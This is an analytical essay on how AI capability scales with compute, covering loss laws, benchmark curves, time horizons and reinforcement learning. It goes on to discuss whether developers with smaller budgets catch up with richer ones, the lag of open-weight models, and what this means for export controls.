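The values of k in the table are for single games, where luck matters a good deal. If a market or a war depends on many separate tests, luck averages out and k rises. For example, a Connect Four program with twice its opponent's compute scores 59% per game. If the two played 101 independent games without draws, it would win the majority about 97% of the time, which corresponds to a k of about 5. The table therefore can't tell us the value of k for competition between AI companies.

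The rules of a game also stay fixed, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A small change in the goal can reverse the effect of compute. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that in queen-odds chess, where one side starts without its queen, a standard program's win rate rose to 35% as its search grew to 800 positions per move, then fell to 25% with further search. The standard search assumes the opponent will also play very well, so it avoids the risky play that a side without a queen needs. A modified search won 58% of its games at 800 positions per move. AI companies must often decide which tasks to improve, and a smaller developer that chooses well may beat a richer one on the tasks its customers care about.

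The controlled experiments also hold the method constant, while real rivals often use different methods. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), general-purpose search programs played 13×13 Hex against KataHex, a program built for the game, and scored 0% at every budget from 100 to 1,600 simulated games per move. KataHex's better method had put it so far ahead that sixteen times the compute made no measurable difference.

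Each AlphaZero program learned from its own games, and none copied a rival's methods or trained on its moves. If each side could use a tenth of the other's effort, a tenfold advantage would shrink to an effective ratio of about five to one under the leakage formula in the previous section. With the Connect Four exponent, the leading program's expected score would fall from 78% to 71%.

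## Measurements of language models against compute

Language models usually have no opponent, so researchers measure how well they predict text, how many test questions they answer correctly and how long a task they can finish. These measures follow different curves as compute grows, even for the same models.

### Loss

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that did come next. The law quoted earlier from Gundlach and colleagues, L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155), is based on DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model. It assumes the developer divides compute between model size and training text in the way that minimizes loss.

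Ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times the compute.

The exponent varies with the fit and the task. Gundlach and colleagues also mention an older fit, from before Chinchilla, with an exponent of 0.057. On that curve, halving the reducible loss would take about 190,000 times the compute. For image classifiers they quote an exponent of 0.35, so halving it would take only about seven times the compute.

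An ideal observer could detect a difference of a few hundredths in loss between two models from a short paragraph of text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the number of tokens needed to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error, is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For a model with ten times its rival's compute, that means about ten tokens if the rival has used 10^20 operations and about 90 if it has used 10^26.

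### Test scores

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A model that scores 95% can gain at most five more percentage points, however much the developer spends, so a plot of scores against the logarithm of compute has to flatten near the top. The curve is usually flat near the bottom too, which makes it S-shaped.

Fogelson and colleagues explain the shape with a simple model. Suppose that an answer consists of T tokens, that every one of them must be right, and that mistakes are independent. If L is the reducible loss per token, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

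Accuracy = e^(−L × T)

The product L × T is roughly the number of mistakes to expect per answer, and it falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. The table starts from a model that makes three mistakes per answer on average.

| Compute, relative to the start | Expected mistakes per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 36% |
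| 10,000 | 0.72 | 49% |
| 1 million | 0.35 | 70% |
| 100 million | 0.17 | 84% |
| 10 billion | 0.08 | 92% |

In the middle of the range, accuracy rises by 11 to 13 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and someone with data only from there would reasonably call the returns logarithmic. Longer answers move the whole curve to the right without making it steeper.

The flat part at the bottom of the curve can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time produces a correct ten-digit answer about 3% of the time, and one that gets each digit right 95% of the time does so 60% of the time. Accuracy on single digits may have improved smoothly between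 those two levels.

When scores are near the maximum, the share of wrong answers is a better guide than the score. That share is roughly equal to L × T, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute, and dividing it by ten (from 90% accuracy to 99%, say) takes nearly three million times. Each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the logarithm of the error rate falls by about the same amount, without limit. Whether returns run out therefore depends on whether a customer cares about the score or about how rare mistakes are.

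Models can score 25% on a four-option test by guessing, and errors in the answer key may keep even a perfect model below 100%. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the curve levelled off at 80%. No model in their data had scored higher, so this ceiling reflects their data and is not evidence of a limit to what models can do.

### The capability index

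Since every test flattens eventually, researchers who want to follow models for years must join easy tests to hard ones. Ho and colleagues did this for their capability score by assuming that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, Q, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores improve beyond that point. The fitted values of Q, D and α are those that best reproduce 1,324 published results. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, is assigned a difficulty of zero to fix the scale.

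The fit used no data on dates or compute. Ho and colleagues then plotted capability against training compute for models whose compute was known, and capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. This is the most direct support for the claim that capability grows logarithmically with spending.

The straight line depends partly on the formula. Near the top of this S-curve, Q is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If mistakes become rarer as a power of compute, Q must therefore rise there in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The scale is logarithmic for much the same reason as the Elo rating, and another formula could have produced a curve from the same test results.

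Estimates of the slope differ by almost a factor of two. The last row of the table comes from a regression by Ho and colleagues that included release date as well as compute.

| Models compared | Slope b | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA family | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
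| All models with known compute | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.24) | 0.51 |
| All models, allowing for release date | about 0.12 | 0.28 |

The family estimates best isolate the effect of compute, because the models in a family share algorithms and data, but each of the three Llama families contributes only four models. Ho and colleagues point out that the figure for all models is too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the improvement attributed to compute in the fit comes from better algorithms.

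Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version of the score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on the index and GPT-5 has 150, a gap of 20 points that corresponds to 0.84 on the original scale. The average Llama slope is therefore about 9 index points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a range of roughly 7 to 11 across families.

Individual models scatter widely around such a line. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Meta trained all three on the same text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. Epoch AI gives them 115, 125 and 128 points. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters multiplied compute by about 9 and added nearly 10 points. Going from 70 to 405 billion multiplied it by 6 and added fewer than 3 points, while a straight line of 9 points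 per tenfold increase in compute would have predicted 7. Returns may be falling below logarithmic, but the shortfall could also be noise, since the interval for the largest model runs from 115 to 131.

Companies might also tune their models to well-known tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading companies had reported results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 higher on the first set, about as much as doubling compute would add, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size.

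A single overall score also leaves out specialisation. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A developer with a small overall lead can be well ahead, or behind, on the work a particular customer needs.

### Time horizon

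In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate, measured in minutes or hours, grows as training compute to the power 0.454, rather than logarithmically. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 2.8.

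If a model can handle one-hour tasks, this power law gives horizons of 2.8, 8 and 23 hours with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute. If returns were logarithmic in hours, with the same gain from the first tenfold increase, the horizons would be 2.8, 4.7 and 6.5 hours. Under any power law, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the logarithm of the horizon, but not to the horizon itself.

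Fogelson and colleagues use a result by Sinha and others to explain why a power law is plausible. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model fails each step with a small probability ε, and that one failure ruins the task. The longest task it completes with probability q then has about

n = −ln(q) / ε

steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes tasks of 69 steps half the time. At 0.5% it completes tasks of about 138 steps. Halving the error doubles the length, however small the error already is, so steady but unimpressive gains in accuracy can turn into rapid growth in task length. The same model predicts much shorter horizons for anyone who needs reliability. At 1% error per step, tasks that succeed four times in five have 22 steps, and tasks that succeed 99 times in 100 have just one.

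The mechanism produces the right kind of curve but does not account for its measured steepness. If the error per step fell as slowly as the reducible loss, the horizon would grow only in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.155.

| Basis of the estimate | Exponent | Horizon with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per step falls like reducible loss | 0.155 | × 1.4 | 90 times |
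| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 0.454 | × 2.8 | 4.6 times |
| Capability score, average Llama slope | 0.62 | × 4.2 | 3.1 times |

Either models improve faster at the steps that matter in these tasks than at predicting text in general, or they learn to correct their mistakes. Real tasks also may not consist of independent steps.

The two measured exponents are closer than they look, because much of the gap between them comes from the choice of model families. The capability score gives 0.44 with the slope for Llama 3.1 alone and 0.55 with the slope for Qwen 2.5. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of their time horizons from benchmark results. They measured the Llama models directly on tasks from METR, the organisation that devised the time horizon, though less carefully than METR usually does.

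They also argue from theory that, because horizons and developers' research and training compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, one must be a power of the other in their model. This argument has the same weakness as Rescher's law, because anything else that grew exponentially in those years would fit equally well. Their experiments covered roughly a 10,000-fold range of compute, and they do not consider the results decisive.

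The largest models in both families fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues suspect that Meta trained its largest Llama on too little text for its size, and the fit improved when they adjusted for this. Even then, a curve whose exponent declines as compute grows fitted slightly better. If OpenAI's compute grows more slowly after about 2028, as the company projects, models would manage week-long tasks two years later than the past trend implies if the exponent is constant, and seven years later if it declines.

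The most relevant of these measures for a customer depends on the job. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in that time, a number that can't fall below zero. The other wants the model to complete the longest possible tasks with a tolerable risk of failure, and each tenfold increase in compute adds more hours to that task length than the last.

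### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

The loss law describes training on existing text. Since late 2024, developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting "reasoning" models write out their working at length before they answer, and users pay for every token. A developer can therefore improve answers by using more compute for reinforcement learning or for inference, where the model writes more tokens per answer.

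In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used benchmark data for OpenAI's models to compare the gains from reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically took 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. If results rise with the logarithm of both, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves results half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. A rival with a tenth of the reinforcement learning compute could then make up the difference by letting its model write about three times as many tokens.

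OpenAI could afford such increases because its spending on reinforcement learning started very low. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the whole budget by 9%. If it takes half, the same increase makes the budget five and a half times as large. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mostly from longer chains of reasoning, so each use of the model will cost more.

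Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on reinforcement learning. In support of the first point, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark result had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, an answer that now needs 100 times the usual inference budget would fall to today's price for an ordinary answer in two to three years. But they also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, so the price of the best available answer has not fallen in the same way.

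The objection about data is harder to answer, because Ord's exchange rate comes from one company's charts and from tests capped at 100%, where the apparent return depends on how close the models already are to the cap. The exchange rate probably also fails for a model trained without reinforcement learning, which has not learned to make good use of a longer chain of reasoning.

Returns to inference compute have a clearer shape when the model simply tries again. According to Fogelson and colleagues, if a program can check each attempt, the share of questions with at least one correct answer after k attempts usually follows

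ln(share solved) = a × k^b

where a and b are negative. This is the formula for test scores given above, with attempts in place of training compute. For illustration, take a model that solves 20% of the questions at the first attempt and a b of −0.3. It solves 45% with 10 attempts, 67% with 100 and 82% with 1,000.

The slow approach to 100% may come from differences in difficulty among the test's questions. If a model had a 20% chance of solving each question per attempt, ten attempts would solve 89% of them and a hundred would solve practically all. Real tests contain some questions that a model almost never gets right, and most of the extra attempts are spent on these, much like the hardest problems in Cotton-Barratt's model of a research field.

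Using more tokens at inference also lengthens time horizons less than more training does. Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis by Ord that found sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on METR's measure, even though the horizon could in principle grow without limit. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, coding agents likewise gained less from each successive tenfold increase in tokens.

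Models that cost more to train also cost more to run. Lohn estimates that, on the Chinchilla trend, running cost grows with the square root of training cost, so 100 times the training budget produces a model that costs 10 times as much per token. A developer with the smaller budget could use its cheaper model to run chains of reasoning up to 10 times as long for the same price per answer. This would not close the gap on questions that the smaller model gets wrong however long the chain is.

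### Compute, dates and methods

Almost every measurement across model families has the same weakness as the chess and Go data, because compute, release dates and methods all advance together. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. At the average Llama slope, that growth accounts for a gain of 0.27 a year on Ho and colleagues' capability score.

Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. If training compute contributed 0.27 a year throughout, everything else contributed about 0.08 before the change and 0.42 after it. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Some of the 0.42 still comes from compute, since reasoning models use far more of it per answer, but a formula with training compute as its only input would not account for the acceleration.

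GPT-5 and Grok 4 show how much factors other than compute can matter. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 used around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. With equal methods, Grok 4 should have been 0.27 ahead, but it was 0.14 behind. Closing that difference of 0.41 with compute alone would take more than a tenfold increase.

This comparison shows that differences in method at the frontier can have a larger effect than a fivefold difference in training compute. It does not refute the logarithmic slope, which applies to developers on the same curve. A regression across companies would need many such pairs to separate the effects of method and compute, but companies treat the training compute of their closed models as a trade secret, so few figures are public for the leading models of 2026. The best estimates of the slope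 therefore come from open models that are now several years old and were trained mostly on existing text.

### A projection from 2023

Lohn's report used such a curve to make predictions that can be checked. He took OpenAI's data on how well GPT-4 and smaller versions of it solved programming problems, assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and extended the curve to larger budgets.

| Training budget | Problems solved, Lohn's estimate | Same start, with the loss exponent of 0.155 |
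|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% | 73% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 80% |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 93% |

The last column applies the formula for test scores to his starting figure. The close match suggests that, at least for these models, success at programming followed much the same curve as the loss on ordinary text.

When Lohn published the projection, it was already out of date as a forecast of what programs would achieve, as he acknowledged. The record on the same problems was already 94.4%, set by adapting GPT-4. On this test, better ways of using an existing model improved results more than a 10,000-fold increase in the training budget would have.

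Lohn also saw early signs that diminishing returns were discouraging companies from building larger models, citing OpenAI's statement that it was not training a GPT-5. The slowdown did not last. By the estimates of Epoch AI and of Gundlach and colleagues, training compute has grown as fast since 2020 as it did from 2010 to 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

At the average Llama slope, raising the capability score from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's through compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much compute. Such a training run would cost about $50 billion at constant prices, based on Lohn's cost figure for GPT-4. Frontier training compute grew only about 50-fold between the two releases, and GPT-5 used less compute than the largest run of its time. Lohn's curve may still describe how much capability a developer gains by spending ten times as much as a rival that uses the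 same methods in the same month, but it could not predict how capable either developer's models would be two years later.

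## Calculations of whether an outspent developer catches up

Even a developer whose budget never grows gets better models every year, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Researchers at MIT have calculated twice whether such a developer eventually catches up with a rival that keeps raising its budget. In 2025 they concluded that it does. A year later, a larger group, including all three original researchers, concluded that the answer depends on how one measures capability.

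### A fixed $1,000 against a growing budget

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues call models trained or run on small budgets "meek". They compare two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 operations. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from the yearly gains given earlier, a factor of 1.4 from cheaper hardware and 2.8 from better algorithms, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year on the fixed budget and 14 on the growing one.

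Under their loss law, with its floor of 1.7, both developers start with a reducible loss of 0.85. It then shrinks by 19% a year on the fixed budget and by 34% on the growing one. After t years the gap between them is

Gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap opens at first because the second term falls faster. Once that term is close to zero, the gap is little more than the poorer developer's own reducible loss, which keeps shrinking. In between, the gap peaks at the moment when both terms are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

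t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

or about 3.3 years. By then the richer developer is spending 70 times as much as its rival, and its lead in loss is 0.20. After ten years it is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but its lead has fallen to 0.09.

The formula for the peak does not include the starting loss of 0.85, so the result holds for any starting budget. The gap is widest 3.3 years after that budget was last enough to train the best model in the world. A budget of $1,000 was last enough in 2017. With the older exponent of 0.057, the formula gives about 9 years, which Gundlach and colleagues round up to 10. *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, Murray's article for MIT's business school, gives a peak at roughly five years, which matches neither exponent's result. The difference is minor because the gap after five years is only 9% below its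 peak.

The gap in loss shrinks, but the time the poorer developer needs to reach its rival's current level keeps growing. After ten years, it has only just reached the level its rival passed after 5.2 years, and it will need another 9.3 years to reach the level its rival has now. This wait grows by about 11 months every year. The poorer developer catches up only in the sense that the difference in loss becomes tiny.

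People who only want to run models do better. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed price per token pays for a model nine times as large each year. Training a model nine times as large takes about 81 times as much compute, so the models a user can afford improve faster than the best models do. Eventually the user can afford the best model available, and the gap closes completely. But somebody else has to train that model and sell or release it.

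### The check against data

Gundlach and colleagues tested both calculations on public data. For users, they compared the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price, based on scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The gap had narrowed quickly, as they expected. But rich developers also sell cheap models, so this comparison does not show whether a developer with a small training budget can keep up.

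They had no compute figures for training budgets, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. They call the result inconclusive and say that the gap appeared to be constant or widening. A widening gap would not yet contradict their calculation. Models with 7 billion parameters were among the best in about 2023, so they calculate that the gap for that size will be largest around 2027.

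*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers' new models improve most in the areas where their previous ones lagged, which is a different kind of catching up. Diminishing returns could explain this, but the data cannot identify the cause.

Gundlach and colleagues also limit their claim to models trained to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on other models' output. Small differences in loss can hide large differences in ability, because the few tokens that depend on arithmetic barely affect the average loss.

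### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues extended the calculation to any smooth measure of capability that never falls as compute grows. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to zero for any steady rates of growth in their effective compute, and "mighty" if the gap persists. Every bounded measure is meek, because both developers approach the same ceiling.

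On a measure without a ceiling, the two developers converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. In the example, ln C rises by 2.64t over t years on the growing budget and by 1.37t on the fixed one. The difference between the two values of ln C keeps growing, but their ratio approaches 1.93. Taking a second logarithm turns this ratio into a difference of ln 1.93, or 0.66. The leader's lead therefore settles at 0.66 on a measure equal to ln ln C and widens without limit on any measure that grows faster.

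The theorem requires that the slope of the measure, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls. Without this condition, a measure could rise in equal jumps spaced further and further apart. It could grow more slowly than log log C on average, yet the follower would be a full jump behind each time the leader reached the next one.

Under purely logarithmic returns, a lead lasts whenever budgets grow at different rates, because log C grows faster than log log C. The table applies five measures to the same two developers. The test score assumes three mistakes per answer at the start, the capability score uses the average Llama slope, and the time horizon starts at one minute and grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454.

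| Measure | Leader's advantage after 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | Vanishes |
| Test score, in points | 5 | 21 | 33 | 25 | Vanishes |
| ln ln C | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.19 | Settles at 0.66 |
| Capability score | 0.21 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 2.14 | Grows steadily |
| Time horizon | 1.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2,650 hours | Grows ever faster |

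Two measures can both converge, but on different schedules. The gap in test scores peaks after about six years, almost three years after the gap in loss starts to shrink. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader's advantage also lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

A persistent lead can be modest. If the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to the reducible loss, the leader makes a seventh as many mistakes as its rival after ten years, and a tenth as many after almost twelve. The square root of ln ln C grows slowly enough for the gap to close eventually, but with these budgets the gap would widen for about 300 years first. For a company or government planning a decade ahead, the size of the gap in that decade matters more than whether it eventually vanishes.

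### Two engineers and one coding agent

The first of the two software engineers described by Fogelson and colleagues wants fewer mistakes on tasks of a few hours, and the second wants the longest possible tasks.

A figure in the paper shows what would happen if one developer kept its budget at the level of GPT-4 while the best models continued on their past trend, assuming their time horizon doubles every seven months. The fixed-budget developer, which gains only from hardware and algorithmic progress, moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed.

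For the first engineer, the gap widens and then narrows. With the constants in the paper, the leader's advantage in success rate peaks at about 10 percentage points on four-minute tasks in early 2025, 34 points on one-hour tasks in late 2026, and 47 points on four-hour tasks around the start of 2028, when the leader succeeds 85% of the time and the follower 38%. By 2033 both nearly always succeed, and the gap is 8 points.

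The gap never closes for the second engineer. In early 2028 the leader's time horizon is about 27 hours longer than the follower's, and by 2033 it is more than 14,000 hours longer. The first engineer would also keep benefiting from the better model if they started assigning longer tasks as agents improved.

Fogelson and colleagues describe these numbers as stylised estimates, not forecasts. A faster trend would bring the peaks forward. The figure also attributes all growth in time horizon to effective compute, and its fixed-budget developer is still well funded, spending $100 million on each model, going by Lohn's estimate for GPT-4.

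Fogelson and colleagues say their framework does not cover rewards that depend only on who is ahead. Even on a bounded measure, the leader would win every contract that goes to the best model, unless luck affects the result.

### If the follower gets less of the progress

The poorer developer's loss catches up with the leader's only because the poorer developer shares in hardware and algorithmic progress. Fogelson and colleagues argue that bounded measures still converge if companies keep some of their advances secret, provided that shared progress doesn't stop completely. This is true in the long run, but convergence can take a very long time. The table keeps the leader's growth at a factor of 14 a year and reduces how much of the shared progress the follower gets.

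| What the follower gets | Growth of its effective compute per year | Largest gap in loss | Gap after 20 years | Yearly growth of the lead in capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and all algorithmic progress | 3.9 times | 0.20, after 3.3 years | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 1.3 times a year | 1.8 times | 0.43, after 4.7 years | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Hardware only | 1.4 times | 0.55, after 5.8 years | 0.30 | 0.39 |

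If the follower gets no algorithmic progress, the gap after 20 years is still larger than the widest gap under full sharing.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much progress developers share, using the MMLU-Pro scores and training compute of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Between the first and last of the paper's three periods, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 a year, which is faster than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. But the whole gain came between the first and second periods, so the yearly rate is very uncertain. For the 122 models from major developers, the regression implies a factor of only about 2.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

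They also found that the major developers all used compute more efficiently than small ones, by factors ranging from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft. These factors include the effects of better data and of using larger models as teachers, as well as secret methods. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After controlling for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

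A constant efficiency advantage adds a fixed amount to a logarithmic lead, and its effect on a bounded measure fades. A growing advantage would make the lead grow faster, but Mertens and colleagues had too little data to test whether the developers' advantages changed over time.

Copying can help a follower more when it is far behind than when it has almost caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower catching up with a leader that has paused, and assumes that knowledge spreads faster when the gap is wider. In the model, the follower quickly closes part of a large gap by copying. Closing the rest depends on its own research, which a shortage of compute slows.

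### Algorithms that favour large budgets

Some new methods may help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that compare the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and only 1/29 to reach a lower loss, which took more compute with either design.

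Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, the researchers estimate that algorithmic progress since 2012 had made training 3,360 times as efficient. Two changes that help larger training runs more, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3 times a year. The middle row of the table above uses that rate, which is probably too low for a developer with a fixed dollar budget, because cheaper chips gradually let it train at larger scales.

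The evidence for this comes from small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to the measured slopes. The result also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.8 figure. That study fitted data from hundreds of past models and found that changes in the scaling exponents had contributed very little to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias toward large scale as conclusively established, which extrapolation from such small experiments cannot support.

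Ho and colleagues also assumed in their main estimates that a new method adds the same amount to capability at every budget. They note that if methods instead steepen the curve, developers with more compute gain more from them, even when budgets stay fixed. In the formula for the lead, b then rises over time, so the lead would grow even if the ratio of the two developers' spending never changed.

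According to Fogelson and colleagues, progress of this kind has the same effect as faster growth of the leader's budget and does not change which measures converge. The table shows that it does change how long they take to converge.

### If the leader's budget stops growing

The assumption that spending multiplies by 3.57 every year cannot hold for long. Starting from $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, the cost of the largest training run would pass $1 trillion in about 2030. After twenty years, the $1,000 budget in the original example would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output. OpenAI's projections, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses, include slower growth.

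Suppose the richer developer stops raising its budget after five years, when it is spending 580 times as much as its rival. On the capability score, its lead then stays at 1.07 and its lead time at 4.7 years. Stopping makes less difference on loss, where the gap after ten years is 0.06 instead of 0.09. This is in line with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a halt to investment growth has little effect on loss.

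If the spending ratio stays constant, a lead measured in ln ln C also shrinks toward zero as C grows. At that constant ratio, purely logarithmic returns are the boundary case, in which the lead stays the same.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that exactly the same measures converge if effective compute grows more slowly, as a power of time instead of exponentially, with a higher power for the leader. A logarithmic lead still grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of elapsed time. The lead gained between the first year and the tenth would not double until the hundredth.

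### Wider access and better performance at the top

A follower can gain an important ability without catching up at all. The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe eventually lets even an individual train a model with that ability, but by then, because of the performance effect, the largest investor's models can do much more.

One example of the access effect is the price of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. The price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, close to the 3.9 that Gundlach and colleagues assume for language models. At a factor of 3.9 a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million after 20 months, $100,000 after five years and $1,000 after about eight and a half years.

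Mertens and colleagues' data show both effects. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold among all developers, including small ones. At the top of the ranking, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period. The researchers attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the top to compute, although some compute figures for closed models are outside estimates. The sample leaves out reasoning models, and training compute mattered somewhat less when the researchers included them.

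Pilz and colleagues add that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into software that people already use. A leader can also lose that advantage by publishing a model's parameters or through theft. In either case, a follower gets the capability without paying for the training.

### Export controls and compute thresholds

Governments that restrict compute rely on a link between compute and capability. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips. American rules have also singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and European rules those trained with more than 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such limits may not keep powerful capabilities from spreading. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations a little over two years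 later. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments would have to monitor far more developers or regulate other things, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls can sustain a lasting gap in capabilities where more is always better, but only delay a rival where good performance has a ceiling. Both conclusions assume that the restricted country still benefits from some progress in hardware and algorithms. Mertens and colleagues give more weight to compute, and think a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to compute than its rivals.

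For dangerous capabilities, the access effect may matter most. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a weapon, many developers will eventually be able to train one, however capable the leader's models are by then. In cyberattacks, the number of targets and the speed of an attack may also matter, and a developer with more compute could keep its advantage there.

A delay can still be useful. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only a few organisations have the most capable models, so regulators can concentrate on them and developers can work out safety procedures. They warn that the same period allows a small group to accumulate power. Pilz and colleagues would use the time to test the leading models for dangerous capabilities and build defences, but they doubt that defence will always be possible. For example, even a much better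 model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

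## Observed leads between AI companies and between countries

Many of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, come from developers with far less compute than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one therefore gives a rough idea of how far a smaller budget sets a developer back.

### Open-weight and closed models

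In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 3 months on average, or about 7 points on its capability index. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI put the average since January at 4 months, or 8 points. The best score has risen by about 16 points a year since April 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes 6 months, not 4. The frontier moves in jumps, so a lag measured in months depends a good deal on when the last jump came.

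Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 analysis in which the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), matched the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag was about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to the 4-month lag above would make it nearly 8 months. Some of the difference between public and private results may come from private testers using hosting services that serve open models badly.

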